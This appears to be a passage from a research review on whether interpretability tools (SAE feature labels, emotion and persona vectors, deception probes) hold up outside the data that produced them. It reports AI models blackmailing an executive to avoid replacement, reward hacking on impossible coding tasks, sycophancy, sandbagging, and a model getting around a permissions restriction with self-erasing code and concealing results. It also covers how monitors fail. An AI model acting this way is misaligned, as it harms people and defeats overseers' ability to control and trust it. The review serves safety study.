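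The label here came from a dataset instead of an explainer. Heindrich and colleagues took 2,000 examples from SQuAD, a collection of passages with questions, in which half the questions had no answer in the passage. They looked for the single features whose activity best separated the two halves. For comparison, they trained a linear probe on the model's full activations. On further SQuAD questions, the best features were right about 80 per cent of the time and the probe about 90 per cent. They then applied both, without retraining, to four other datasets:

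- IDK, which has short passages and questions in the style of SQuAD.
- BoolQ, which has yes-or-no questions about a passage.
- Equations, some of which contain a variable without a value. If *n* = 17 and *u* = 38, for example, nobody can work out *n* × *t*.
- Questions about a person's age, where the person is either a celebrity, such as the actor Gerard Butler, or somebody unknown.

At layer 31, several features and the probe did well on the equations. A few features matched the probe on IDK, but features did badly on BoolQ. Some did well on the questions about celebrities, where the probe did badly. At layer 20, only one of the leading features beat chance on the celebrity questions. A good score on SQuAD was therefore a poor guide to which features would work elsewhere. Adding more features to the detector raised its score on SQuAD, but on other datasets the larger detector did no better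 than the best single feature.

The SAEs may still have had a general feature for answerability. When Heindrich and colleagues searched each dataset separately, they found good features for BoolQ, the equations and the celebrity questions, even at layer 20, but these were not the features they had selected using SQuAD. Results were considerably worse when they started the search from BoolQ instead. The unanswerable questions in BoolQ came from pairing a passage with a question about a similar passage, so a feature could score well there just by detecting the mismatch.

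The datasets also define "answerable" differently. In SQuAD, the answer has to be in the passage. The passage about Gerard Butler doesn't give his age, so the question is answerable only if the model already knows who he is. A feature that represents "the passage contains the answer" should be inactive in both the celebrity and the non-celebrity cases. It would fail to tell them apart, but the mistake would be in labelling it "answerability", which is broader than anything SQuAD could test. The results alone don't show whether the features that failed were narrow in this way or tracked some quirk of SQuAD. Linear probes have the same problem, and it is more serious when the property is deception.

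### Coffee, coffins and cups of poison

A label can fail within one language too, when a word or phrase appears in a new context. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) examined features of Llama 3.1 8B that OpenAI's o4-mini had labelled. They tried to reproduce on an open model what Anthropic reported for Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024, that SAEs produce interpretable features and that researchers can use these to steer the model.

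The basic results held. A feature in layer 18 labeled "mentions of coffee and related terms" was active on "coffee" and "espresso", and also on German and Japanese translations of the same text. It was more active on sentences more closely related to coffee, although it was not active on some specialist words, such as "portafilter" and "crema". When Ronge and colleagues amplified it, the model completed "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita.

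A feature in layer 29 is labelled "references to coffee", but it responds to the token "coff", so it is also active on "coffin". When Ronge and colleagues suppressed it while the model completed a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin". The label is wrong, although the feature has the same trigger and the same effect in text about coffee shops and text about funerals. Similarly, a feature labelled "Morocco" responds to "mor" in words such as "morsel" and "morals". Another, labelled as exposure to hazards or influential experiences, is just as active on the exposure of a photograph.

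In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) found a subtler mismatch of this kind in Gemma 2 2B. They looked for the SAE feature that best corresponded to each initial letter. The one for "b" was also active on "getBean" and "listBox", and these features generally favoured tokens with the letter in second place. A rule for "b" had an F1 score of 0.93 on held-out tokens but only 0.55 on the whole vocabulary. F1 combines precision *P* and recall *R* as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), so it is high only when both are high. The SAE had learned something closer to "this letter near the start of the word", which a test on a limited set of tokens did not reveal.

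Some features depend on surrounding words in ways their labels don't describe. One labelled "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee" is inactive on "coffee" by itself. It responds mainly to whatever follows "cup of" or "drank", including "poison". Another, on coffee's origins and effects, is active on "Africa" in "coffee from Africa" but not in "zebras from Africa". This is reasonable for a coffee feature, but a reader who saw it active on "Africa" might think it was about geography.

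Features with similar labels can also behave differently. Layer 18 has five features whose labels mention coffee. For each one, Ronge and colleagues chose ten phrases that fitted its label better than the other four labels, such as "WiFi" for a feature about café culture. The feature with the matching label was the most active in only two of the five sets. Another feature, labelled as being about climate change, was active on more than 96 per cent of all tokens, almost none of which can have concerned the climate.

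Their steering results were less predictable than the margarita example suggests. Amplifying a tennis feature by a factor of 1 changed the model's favourite sport from baseball to soccer, and only a factor of 2 produced tennis. A feature for coffee and health worked at a strength of 5, but at 6 and 8 the model first mentioned tea, and at 8 its grammar began to break down. At every strength they tried, a pigeon feature made the model name the American robin as an example of a bird. Each result is a single 70-token continuation with one fixed random seed. The model might have written about soccer after any small disturbance, so the odd cases are weaker evidence than repeated runs would be.

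### How much can a few failures show?

Ronge and colleagues acknowledge that they lacked the resources for a representative sample, so they argue from examples. They reason that even a few easily found failures are cause for concern if SAE features are to be a serious option in safety-critical settings.

The study's failures were hand-picked, so they do not measure how often labels fail. Its 32 SAEs contain about a million features in total, and it discusses a small fraction of them. Even if only one label in ten thousand were wrong, there would be about a hundred bad labels to find. The well-behaved features were hand-picked too, so the study cannot show which kind is typical. Estimating a rate requires a systematic sample. Karne found that features missed between 7 and 35 per cent of sentences, depending on the layer and language. Kim and colleagues estimated that about half of the features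 in one SAE had labels that explained them well.

How much the reply matters depends on how the labels are used. A developer who wants a single feature to raise an alarm when a user asks about weapons can test that feature directly and ignore the labels on all the others. The coffin example shows that such a test is necessary, but not that the feature would fail it. An auditor, by contrast, might search a directory for every feature labelled "deception" and be reassured when none is active. Nobody has tested each of those labels on the text at hand, and the auditor can't tell a bad label from a good one by reading it. The auditor therefore needs to know what share of labels are bad, which can't be estimated from a few examples.

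The premise is strongest when somebody is trying to cause a failure. Users who want to avoid detection need only one language, script or phrasing that doesn't activate a feature, however rare it is in ordinary text, so a low average miss rate offers little protection against them. Most of the mislabelled features that Ronge and colleagues describe, however, activate on too many inputs, which would produce false alarms. The misses Karne reports are more relevant to evasion.

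### Concepts missing from the SAE's training data

Researchers can only label features that an SAE has learned, and these depend on the text used to train it. In *FaithfulSAE*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) suspected that training an SAE on text unlike anything the model would produce leads to features that reflect the text more than the model. They therefore had each model generate the training text for its SAE, prompted only with the marker that opens a document. They generated roughly 100 million tokens for most models and compared the resulting SAEs with others trained on web pages or instruction datasets.

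To test how stable the features were, Cho and colleagues trained each SAE twice, changing only the random starting values, and counted how many features in one had a close match in the other (paired one to one, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7). For Pythia 2.8B, which had not been trained to follow instructions, 29 per cent of features matched when the SAE learned from the model's own text, compared with 13 to 22 per cent for the instruction collections. For the smaller Pythia 1.4B, two of the three instruction collections did almost exactly as well as the model's own text. Contrary to what the hypothesis would suggest, web pages gave more stable features than the model's own text in nine of ten comparisons. Cho and colleagues think this is because web text is already familiar to these models and more varied than the text the models had generated.

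SAEs trained on the models' own text had the advantage on other measures. In five of seven models, they had fewer features that were active on more than a tenth of random strings of tokens. They also did better in 12 of 18 tests of whether a classifier could recover properties of a text from the SAE's output. Cho and colleagues did not assess whether individual features were easier to interpret, so it is unclear whether labels would improve.

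The experiment does show that both the choice of text and chance affect which features researchers find. For Llama 3.1 8B, only 9 to 11 per cent of features reappeared when the random starting values changed, whichever text the SAE was trained on. A labelled feature in one SAE may therefore have no close counterpart in another SAE for the same model. The effect of training text also makes the Serbian results harder to explain. If the SAE's training text contained little Cyrillic Serbian, the SAE might miss the meaning of a sentence that Gemma represents perfectly well. A probe trained directly on Gemma's activations for Cyrillic Serbian could help to show whether Gemma fails to represent the meaning or the SAE fails to detect it.

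Zhang and colleagues explain geometrically why an SAE's behaviour on unfamiliar inputs is hard to foresee. In the simplest kind of SAE, a feature works like a linear probe and is active everywhere on one side of a flat boundary in activation space. Training places the boundary where it helps to reconstruct familiar activations. It puts no direct constraint on which unfamiliar ones fall on the active side. Let *C* be the set of inputs that fit a concept and *N* the set on which the feature is active. The errors are the inputs that belong to one set but not the other:

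*C* Δ *N* = (*C* \ *N*) ∪ (*N* \ *C*).

*N* may contain none of the test data, so the label appears perfect. But it can still cover large regions where the test had no data, and new kinds of input may fall there. Requiring several features to be active at once removes some of *N*. Under idealised conditions, Zhang and colleagues prove an upper bound on the avoidable error that shrinks in proportion to *m*^(−2/(*r*−1)), where *m* is the number of features and *r* the number of dimensions. With hundreds of dimensions, this bound shrinks very slowly as features are added.

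They also tested what happens when a concept is entirely absent from an SAE's training data. This test used pictures rather than text, with activations from the vision model DINOv3 on ten classes of image. They trained some SAEs without any pictures of the tench, a freshwater fish. In one SAE design, a single feature identified tench with an F1 of 0.98 when the class was in the training data, and the best combination of features still reached 0.80 when it was not. In the simpler design described above, F1 fell from 0.87 to 0.74. Without tench in training, this design's best combination was nearly always right when active (precision 0.94) but missed about two in five tench pictures (recall 0.61).

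An SAE can therefore partly represent a concept missing from its training data, using features it learned for other things. But the test was favourable, because tench was the easiest of the ten classes to separate from the rest. Leaving tench out also hardly changed the results for the other nine classes, so checking only those would not have revealed the gap. Zhang and colleagues needed labelled pictures of tench to find the right combination of features. Someone monitoring a language model for a kind of behaviour that nobody has yet described would have no such examples.

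## Do emotion and personality vectors from generated text hold in realistic transcripts?

An SAE may never learn a feature for the concept a researcher cares about. To make a concept vector, the researcher instead chooses the concept and has a language model write the examples. This makes it easy to get a vector for "desperate" or "sycophantic", but the vector's label is based on text that a model wrote on request. The study of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that produced the "desperate" vector also checked its vectors on several other kinds of text, including long transcripts of the model at work.

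### How the stories shape the vectors

Sofroniew and colleagues spread the 1,200 stories for each emotion over 100 topics, such as a tenant who receives an eviction notice, with 12 stories on each. The prompt banned the emotion word and its direct synonyms, so the stories had to convey the emotion through actions, dialogue, thoughts and bodily sensations. If *m*ₑ is the mean activation over the stories for emotion *e*, two subtractions give the vector *v*ₑ:

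*u*ₑ = *m*ₑ − (1/171) Σⱼ *m*ⱼ  and  *v*ₑ = *u*ₑ − Σₖ (*u*ₑ·*p*ₖ) *p*ₖ.

The first subtraction removes the mean over all emotions. Every emotion has stories on the same topics, so 12 calm stories about an eviction balance the 12 desperate ones, and the topic largely cancels out. The second removes the directions *p*ₖ that account for half the variation in activations on emotionally neutral dialogues. Neither removes what accompanies desperation in every topic, such as debts, deadlines and threats.

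Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, tested how well those accompanying words can identify an emotion without a language model. Barenholtz represented each story by the average of its words' static vectors, which ignores word order, and built emotion directions much as the original study did. A static word vector is a fixed list of numbers for one word, computed from the other words that usually appear near it. Because the original stories are not public, Barenholtz used 709 stories about 12 emotions, which another model wrote from the same prompt.

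On topics held back for testing, these directions separated each emotion from the other 11 with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.88. They picked the right emotion out of 12 for 41 to 51 per cent of stories, compared with 11 per cent for always choosing the most common one. Even the static vectors of the emotion words, without any stories, reached an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.80. A vector built from stories that never use the word "desperate" may therefore still represent only the vocabulary of desperate situations. A language model that passes the same test may be using only the information in averaged word vectors, or much more.

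Better evidence comes from prompts whose wording hardly changes. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote a message from a user who has taken Tylenol (paracetamol) for back pain, and varied only the number of milligrams. They measured activity at the colon after "Assistant", just before the model's reply. As the dose rose to life-threatening levels, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less active. Barenholtz acknowledges that averaging word vectors cannot explain this.

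In one variant, the user feels great, has no more pain and wants help getting more Tylenol. Early layers showed no clear difference between 1,000 and 8,000 mg. In late layers, the "terrified" vector was more active for the higher dose, although the user sounds equally cheerful in both. The vector must therefore be responding to something the model has inferred about the situation. These few templates cannot show whether that is better described as terror or danger, because both rise with the dose.

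### Other documents and other models

Sofroniew and colleagues also tested the vectors on existing web documents, books and chat logs, and the passages with the strongest activity illustrated the right emotions. They then wrote 12 user messages that imply an emotion without naming it, such as one from someone whose dog died that morning. The matching vectors were generally active before the reply, but "loving" was active in all 12 cases, including a message about a colleague who steals credit. Sofroniew and colleagues attribute this to the assistant's tendency to respond with empathy. Reading the "loving" label as a description of the user's message would therefore be wrong most of the time.

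Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, repeated this part of the study on a version of Gemma 2 27B that Google had not trained as an assistant. Claude again wrote 205,200 stories from the same prompt. On 47,274 documents from the same public sources, the most active passages were mostly relevant to the emotion, but the single most active token often was not. At least 52 per cent of the vectors peaked on tokens that Hollowell classes as structurally non-conceptual. Even in documents containing the emotion word, the peak fell on that word only 6.1 per cent of the time.

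A peak on an uninformative token may still reflect the sentiment of the passage. Hollowell cites earlier work that found language models gather sentiment at neutral positions such as punctuation marks and names. But some activity on the "desperate" and "surprised" vectors fell on negation contractions such as "don't" and on text unrelated to emotion. An alarm triggered by a single token would be harder to interpret than an average over a passage, at least in Gemma.

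Which model writes the stories can also matter. In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) made emotion vectors for two small open models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, from stories written by each of them. They then compared the two main directions in which the vectors differ with human ratings of emotion words for valence (how pleasant the emotion is) and arousal (how intense it is). The table gives the highest correlation at any layer.

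| Model examined | Writer of the stories | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | Apertus-8B | 0.72 | 0.17 |
| Apertus-8B | Gemma-4-E4B | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Apertus-8B | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Gemma-4-E4B | 0.83 | 0.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (original study, one layer) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.81 | 0.66 |

Valence is strong in every row, but arousal roughly doubles or more in both models when Gemma writes the stories instead of Apertus. Van der Ben and colleagues suggest that Gemma's stories contain more cues to intensity. However, they used only nine stories per emotion, compared with 1,200 in the original study, and both models processed the same nine. An unrepresentative set of Apertus stories could therefore have lowered the arousal figures for both models, so repeating the comparison with new stories would help.

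The best layer also differed between models. In Apertus, valence was nearly absent from the first half of the network. In Gemma-4-E4B, on the Apertus stories, it peaked in the first half and was close to zero by layer 18 of 42. Sofroniew and colleagues took most of their readings about two-thirds of the way through Claude. At that depth in another model, a vector labeled as an emotion could have little of the expected structure.

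### What the vectors did "in the wild"

In the "in the wild" part of their study, Sofroniew and colleagues used transcripts from more than 6,000 scenarios that Anthropic used to evaluate Claude. Claude was acting as the assistant in these transcripts, whereas in the stories it had been writing about fictional characters. For each vector, they ranked the transcripts by the vector's mean activity on the assistant's tokens and inspected the top 50.

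Several of the examples they describe look quite unlike the stories:

- A user asks about a payment term in an attached contract, but there is no attachment. The "surprised" vector is barely active on the request and then spikes as the model's reasoning turns to the missing file.
- In the half-million-token coding session, the "happy" vector falls as the "desperate" vector becomes active.
- A user wants features that will keep young, low-income players spending on games of chance. The "angry" vector is active while the model reasons about the harm and weaker once it refuses.
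- A user writes in jumbled technical language. The "afraid" vector is active as the model considers whether the person is unwell, and the "loving" vector as it plans a patient reply.

In each case, a reader can see why the label might apply. A model's reasoning about a missing file is very different from a paragraph of fiction, so vectors that reflected only the style of the stories would be unlikely to produce this pattern. But Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that the "surprised" vector may respond broadly to cases where an assumption turns out to be false. The contract example fits that description at least as well as it fits surprise.

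The top 50 transcripts are less than 1 per cent of the total. At best, they show that a label has good precision when the vector is very active. Checking only active passages can't measure recall, because the vector could have been inactive in hundreds of other transcripts that fit the label. Averaging over the assistant's tokens also favours transcripts with sustained activity, since a sharp rise over 20 tokens barely changes the mean of a 10,000-token response.

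Evaluations are also an unusual sample of a model's behavior. Anthropic's automated auditing agent produced the transcripts behind most of the short examples. Dilemmas and odd requests are probably much more common in those transcripts than in ordinary use, where people ask for recipes, translations and help with spreadsheets. A vector that rarely activates wrongly on evaluation transcripts could still produce many false alarms in ordinary use, because there are so many more ordinary conversations.

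Sofroniew and colleagues also examined transcripts of tasks that Claude had performed during training, clustering those with the highest activity on a subset of the vectors. In most, the model was either playing an emotional character, as the task required, or reading about a happy or distressing situation. A minority were more interesting. The "panicked" vector was active when an interface froze or when a document claimed 20 customers and the model counted 21. The "unsettled" vector was active when the model repeatedly checked the same answer. So "panicked" may be a precise label for text to which panic is relevant, but an imprecise one for the assistant responding as a panicked person would.

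### Whose emotion, and for how long?

The emotion vectors mostly represent whichever emotion is relevant to the current text and to what the model is about to write, whereas a person who receives terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence. In eight messages where the user's emotion differed from the expected tone of the reply, the vectors' activity at the end of the message had almost no correlation with their activity at the colon just before the reply (0.11). Activity at the colon predicted activity during the reply well (0.87).

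In the blackmail test, described below, Claude plays an email assistant and discovers that Kyle, an executive, is having an affair. The "desperate" vector rises sharply on an email in which Kyle begs a colleague to keep the affair secret. It is active again later, when Claude reasons about its own options and decides to blackmail him. A monitor that measured the vector across the whole transcript could not distinguish Kyle's desperation from the assistant's. Measuring only the assistant's tokens would help, except when the assistant is writing fiction or summarising someone else's troubles.

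Sofroniew and colleagues also looked for a lasting emotional state. They had a model write dialogues in which a character had a given emotion but might express it, hide it or talk about something else, and trained a classifier to identify which of 15 emotions the character had. Guessing would be right 6.7 per cent of the time. The classifier's accuracy on dialogues held back for testing was as follows.

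| What the character does with the emotion | Accuracy, per cent |
|---|---|
| Expresses it naturally | 71 |
| Hides it | 76 |
| Discusses a neutral topic | 39 |
| Writes a story | 76 |
| Discusses other people | 83 |

The classifier met the usual standard for recognising emotions that a character does not show, but when Sofroniew and colleagues ran it over natural documents, its activity was very low and the passages that activated it most strongly had little discernible emotional content. They concluded that it may have learned quirks of the generated dialogues. This failure gives some support to the story-based vectors, because it shows that inspecting top passages can expose a bad label.

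The paper gives other reasons for caution. The vectors come from synthetic stories rather than the assistant's ordinary behaviour, and probably still reflect some quirks of those stories. Claude may have persistent emotional states, or representations specific to the assistant, that these methods miss. The comparison of Claude before and after its training as an assistant assumes that each vector kept its meaning, although the results were consistent with this. Other representations also contribute to blackmail and cheating, and the study did not try to identify them all.

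### What happened when researchers changed the vectors

The evidence so far shows when the vectors are active. To see whether they affect what Claude does, Sofroniew and colleagues steered with them in two tests of misbehaviour. In the blackmail scenario, the assistant learns from company emails that another system will soon replace it and that Kyle, who is in charge of the replacement, is having an affair. They ran this test on an earlier version of the model. They measured steering strength as a fraction of the average size of the activations.

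| Steering at strength 0.05 | Blackmail, per cent of runs |
|---|---|
| None | 22 |
| Towards "desperate" | 72 |
| Away from "desperate" | 0 |
| Towards "calm" | 0 |
| Away from "calm" | 66 |

(In a shorter summary, Sofroniew and colleagues give the 22 per cent as a figure for a suite of such scenarios. The full paper gives it for this one.)

The second test covered seven programming tasks that nobody could complete honestly. One required a function to add up a long list faster than the programming language allows. The model could admit that the task was impossible, or it could reward hack by using a trick that passed the task's tests without solving the problem. As steering towards "desperate" went from −0.1 to +0.1, the rate of reward hacking rose from about 5 to about 70 per cent. Over the same range for "calm", it fell from about 65 to about 10 per cent.

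These are large effects in the expected direction, on behaviour that none of the stories was about. They support the use claim for the two labels in these tests. Some of the other results are harder to predict from the labels. Steering towards "happy" and towards "sad" both made blackmail less common, so whether the emotion is positive or negative doesn't fully explain the effect. Steering towards "angry" made blackmail more common at low strength and less common at high strength. At high strength, the model told the whole company about the affair instead of using it as a threat, which few people would consider an improvement.

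Steering Claude towards "loving" made it more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to tell users what they want to hear. When one user claimed to paint future events, the steered model encouraged the belief, whereas the unsteered model politely questioned it. Steering away from "loving" reduced sycophancy but made the replies harsher.

Natural variation gives weaker support than steering. Across six versions of the blackmail prompt, with 50 runs each, the "desperate" vector tended to be more active and the "calm" vector less active on prompts that led to more blackmail. Six prompts are too few to tell how well the vectors' activity would predict blackmail in a new situation. The steering strengths do not help answer this, because they are set relative to the whole activation rather than to how much the "desperate" vector's activity varies without steering.

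### Would an emotion monitor catch dangerous behaviour?

Sofroniew and colleagues suggest measuring emotion vectors while a model is in use, so that a spike in "desperate" or "angry" could lead to extra checks on the output or review by a person. A model may respond to many different situations with something like desperation, so nobody would need to list every bad action in advance. The vectors could also reveal problems that don't show in the text. When steering towards "desperate" made Claude cheat on the summing task, its reasoning stayed composed, so a monitor that read only the transcript would have found no emotional warning.

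Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, doubts that the vectors represent what their labels suggest. Sofroniew and colleagues argue that the model has functional emotions, meaning representations of emotion concepts that influence its behaviour much as the emotions would influence a person's. They do not claim that the model feels anything. Peiris proposes that the model instead represents features of its situation, such as how many options remain, whether anyone is watching and whether an action can be undone. People describe such situations in emotional words, so a vector made from emotional stories would capture only part of this representation.

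| | If the vectors represent functional emotions | If they partly reflect the situation |
|---|---|---|
| "Desperate" rises before cheating | Desperation helps to cause the cheating | Having no honest way to finish causes both |
| Steering changes behaviour | It acts on the cause | It acts on a stand-in, and works where the two are closely related |
| The model hides a violation | Emotion vectors remain informative | They may be flat, because hiding need not resemble any emotion |
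| A monitor for strong emotions | Can give early warning | Misses dangerous behaviour with no emotional counterpart |

Peiris mainly discusses evidence from the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which is Anthropic's report on how it tested that more capable model. In one set of tests, steering towards positive emotions made destructive actions more common, and steering towards negative ones made them less common. A monitor that treated negative emotion as the danger sign would therefore track the wrong emotions in those tests. In another set, however, the "desperate" vector became more active before the model cheated. A vector for the personality trait "perfectionist" also made the model more careful, as negative emotions did. Peiris's explanation is that both put the model in a situation that calls for caution.

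Peiris also describes a case where the model tried to prove something unprovable. The "desperate" vector rose while the model made genuine attempts and fell once it settled on a trivial approach. "Hopeful" and "satisfied" then rose as it presented an incorrect proof. Peiris finds this odd if the vectors represent emotions, since the model had achieved nothing. But people are often relieved by an answer that they wrongly believe is correct, or that will at least end the task, so the episode fits either hypothesis.

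Peiris also argues that if desperation were the cause, amplifying it should have produced visibly desperate behaviour. That doesn't follow, because people can act out of desperation and still look calm. Peiris later writes that steering towards desperation changed the tone of the output but not the behaviour. In the case under discussion, however, Sofroniew and colleagues found that cheating increased while the tone stayed the same.

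The episodes in which Mythos Preview concealed something are more telling. In one, it used self-erasing code to get around a permissions restriction. In another, it widened a confidence interval so that its result would not look suspicious. The system card reports that SAE features labelled as concealment, strategic manipulation and avoiding suspicion were active, but does not report measurements of the emotion vectors. Peiris proposes measuring the vectors on these episodes, and the SAE features on the episodes of cheating, to see whether the vectors or the features change first.

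If the emotion vectors were flat during concealment, a monitor based on them would miss the concealment, which would be important whichever hypothesis is right. It would not refute functional emotions, however, because Sofroniew and colleagues never claimed that emotion drives all misbehaviour. The SAE labels are not a neutral standard of comparison either. "Avoiding suspicion" is a short description of a feature, and it can be wrong in the same ways as other SAE labels.

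The system card contains one direct comparison between the two kinds of feature. An SAE feature for unsafe and risky code had a cosine similarity of about 0.13 with its ten nearest emotion vectors, all of which represent intense negative emotions. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles, so this feature's direction is mostly different from that of any single emotion vector. Its overlap with the space spanned by all 171 vectors could be greater. Peiris suggests computing the same similarity for the concealment features, which would require no new transcripts.

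### Vectors for personality traits

Eight months before the emotion study appeared, Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) described a similar method for traits such as evil, sycophancy and hallucination (making things up). The material comes from the model's own answers instead of stories about characters. *Persona Matters* (2026), which applies the method to writing and marking short answers, sets out the steps:

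1. Write five instructions that encourage the trait and five that encourage its opposite.
2. Have the model answer 20 questions under both kinds of instruction.
3. Have another language model rate each answer, and keep those that score at least 50 out of 100 for showing the intended trait and for coherence.
4. Average the activations over the words of each answer, and subtract the mean for one kind from the mean for the other.

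For a trait *t*, with *D*⁺ and *D*⁻ as the two sets of answers and *h*(*x*) as the mean activation over answer *x*, the result at one layer is

*v*ₜ = (1/|*D*⁺|) Σ *h*(*x*) − (1/|*D*⁻|) Σ *h*(*x*),

where the first sum runs over *D*⁺ and the second over *D*⁻.

Anthropic tested the vectors on two open models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Steering with the "evil" vector made the model describe unethical acts, and steering with the "sycophancy" vector made it flatter the user. To test whether the vectors could be used for monitoring, the researchers wrote instructions that ranged from discouraging a trait to encouraging it. The vector's activity before an answer predicted how strongly the answer would show the trait.

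This supports the prediction claim, but under conditions close to those that produced the vector, since in both cases an instruction told the model how to behave. The vector might partly represent having received such an instruction. If so, it would perform well in this test but poorly on a conversation where the model gradually starts flattering the user without being told to. Anthropic says monitoring could detect gradual drift over a conversation, but the experiment varied instructions and did not follow long conversations.

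Anthropic used real chat data to test a different question, whether the vectors could predict which conversations would change a model's personality if it were trained on them. The data came from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million conversations between people and chatbots. The researchers used the vectors to score each conversation by how much it should increase a trait, then trained models on high-scoring, low-scoring and random conversations. High-scoring conversations produced more of the trait than random ones, and low-scoring conversations usually produced less. This remained true after another language model had removed the conversations that openly showed the trait.

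This is a demanding test for a label made from artificial instructions, because people wrote their side of the conversations for their own purposes. It is also one of the few results on real chat data where success doesn't depend on a reader judging that a passage fits the label. But the result is about groups of conversations, while a live monitor has to classify each one individually, and a score that is right on average can still be wrong about many of them.

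The selected conversations also suggest that the labels may be too narrow. Requests for romantic or sexual roleplay activated the sycophancy vector. Anthropic presents these as cases a person might overlook, and the training results suggest that some of them do make a model more sycophantic. But going along with a roleplay is different from flattery, and "complying with what the user wants" might describe the vector better. The difference may not matter to a developer choosing training data, but a tool that used the vector to warn people when a chatbot is flattering them would raise false alarms during innocent roleplay.

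Trait vectors made by the same method can behave differently in different models. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) tested 53 traits on Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. A language model rated how strongly each answer showed the trait, from 0 to 100. They called a trait natural if it scored at least 70 without steering and steering added no more than 10 points. A trait was steerable if it started below 70 and gained at least 10 points. It was intractable if it started below 70 and barely changed, or if the method produced no usable vector.

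Of 19 general personality traits, 16 were steerable in Qwen and only 7 in gpt-oss. All nine traits related to carrying out tasks, such as being resourceful or goal-oriented, were natural in both models. Steering provides little evidence for or against the labels of these nine traits, because a trait that already scores 90 has little room to rise. They are also the traits most relevant to long tasks. When Zeng and colleagues steered Qwen with two general traits at once, some pairs of steerable traits interfered so much that both became clearly weaker. An effect found with one vector alone may therefore not hold when another is also strong.

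The method failed completely for "evil" in gpt-oss because the model refused to write the evil answers. Safety training that makes a model refuse can therefore prevent researchers from collecting the examples they need for a monitor. Zeng and colleagues instead took a vector from a fine-tuned variant of the model and used it to steer the original. The original then showed the trait, although some refusals remained in its written reasoning. This result shows that the vector can push the original model towards evil answers, but not that the vector would be active if the model began to give such answers without steering.

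## Do probes trained on simple prompts work on realistic conversations?

Anthropic's trait vectors come from answers that a model gave under opposite instructions. Many deception probes are built from similar pairs of prompts, but their developers want to use them as alarms, so each probe also needs a threshold and a known error rate. The usual starting point is a 2025 study by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models for deceptive behaviour. They trained a probe on simple facts and tested it on scenarios such as a model concealing insider trading.

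### From paired prompts to an alarm

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain et al., 2026) describes the method and builds on it. Researchers write two instructions, one beginning "Pretend you are an honest person" and the other with "deceptive" in place of "honest". After each, they insert the same fact as if the model had said it, for example that the blue whale is the largest mammal. They run the model on both texts and record its activations on every token of the fact except the last five. The fact is the same in both texts, so any difference between the activations must come from the instruction.

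Logistic regression then turns each activation *x* into an estimated probability that the instruction was the deceptive one:

*p*(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*w*·*x* + *b*))).

Training chooses the direction *w* and the constant *b* that minimise

*L* = −Σᵢ [*y*ᵢ log *p*(*x*ᵢ) + (1 − *y*ᵢ) log(1 − *p*(*x*ᵢ))],

where *y*ᵢ is 1 for activations from the deceptive version and 0 for the others. A confident wrong answer adds most to *L*.

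In use, the probe scores each of the *n* tokens of a reply, and the detector takes the average,

*s* = (1/*n*) Σⱼ (*w*·*x*ⱼ + *b*),

and raises an alarm if *s* is above a threshold τ. To set τ, researchers can run the probe on ordinary conversations and pick the score that, say, 1 per cent of them exceed. AUROC needs no threshold, which makes it convenient for comparing probes. But two probes with the same AUROC can have very different recall at a 1 per cent false-positive rate.

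Apollo's probe had an AUROC above 0.96 on tests that included insider trading and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a safety evaluation), even though these scenarios have little in common with statements about whales. However, the probe also sometimes fired on honest replies.

### Deception, or an instruction to deceive?

The same statement appears under both instructions, so a probe trained on these pairs can only learn what changes inside the model when someone tells it to be deceptive, rather than how to tell a lie from the truth.

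*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) presents evidence that a probe trained on instructed lies detects the instruction rather than the lie. Kumar told Google's Gemma 3 models to answer factual questions either honestly or falsely, and trained probes on their answers. Between 29 and 41 per cent of the answers meant to be false may have been correct. On the 4-billion-parameter model, the probe separated these failed lies from honest answers about as well as it separated real lies from honest answers (AUROC 0.999 and 0.998). "Told to deceive" would therefore be a more accurate label than "deceiving". Such a probe might still be useful for monitoring intent, but it can't show whether a particular answer is false.

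von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested earlier probes on models playing characters who reject established facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They first compared the character's false answers with true answers that the model gave as an ordinary assistant. Here a probe could succeed just by recognising the character's prompt, so they then placed both answers after that prompt. In a separate test of obedience, the model had to add 7 and 6 and write the answer in square brackets. The correct answer broke the formatting rule and the wrong one followed it. The table gives AUROC for Llama 3.3 70B.

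| Probe | Answers under different prompts | Both under the character's prompt | Obedience test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo, paired instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Apollo, short role-play scenarios | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| New probe by von Klinski and colleagues | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

Whether 0.438 is a failure depends on what "deception" means. Von Klinski and colleagues count an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the model would say as an ordinary assistant. But a character who believes that the Earth is flat is sincere in saying so and insincere in saying that it is round, so a probe for insincerity might reasonably rank the two answers in the opposite order. The obedience test result is harder to explain this way, because no character in that test has unusual beliefs about arithmetic. Its score of 0.170 means that the probe usually rated the true answer as more deceptive,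 apparently because that answer broke a rule.

Natarajan and colleagues describe a similar case in which a prompt told the model to act as a Boeing spokesperson and protect the company's reputation, even by omitting information. When an airline executive asked whether Boeing had known about software problems before the 737 MAX crashes, the model answered truthfully, but the Apollo-style probe flagged the answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may treat honesty as deceptive when the model's role requires it to lie.

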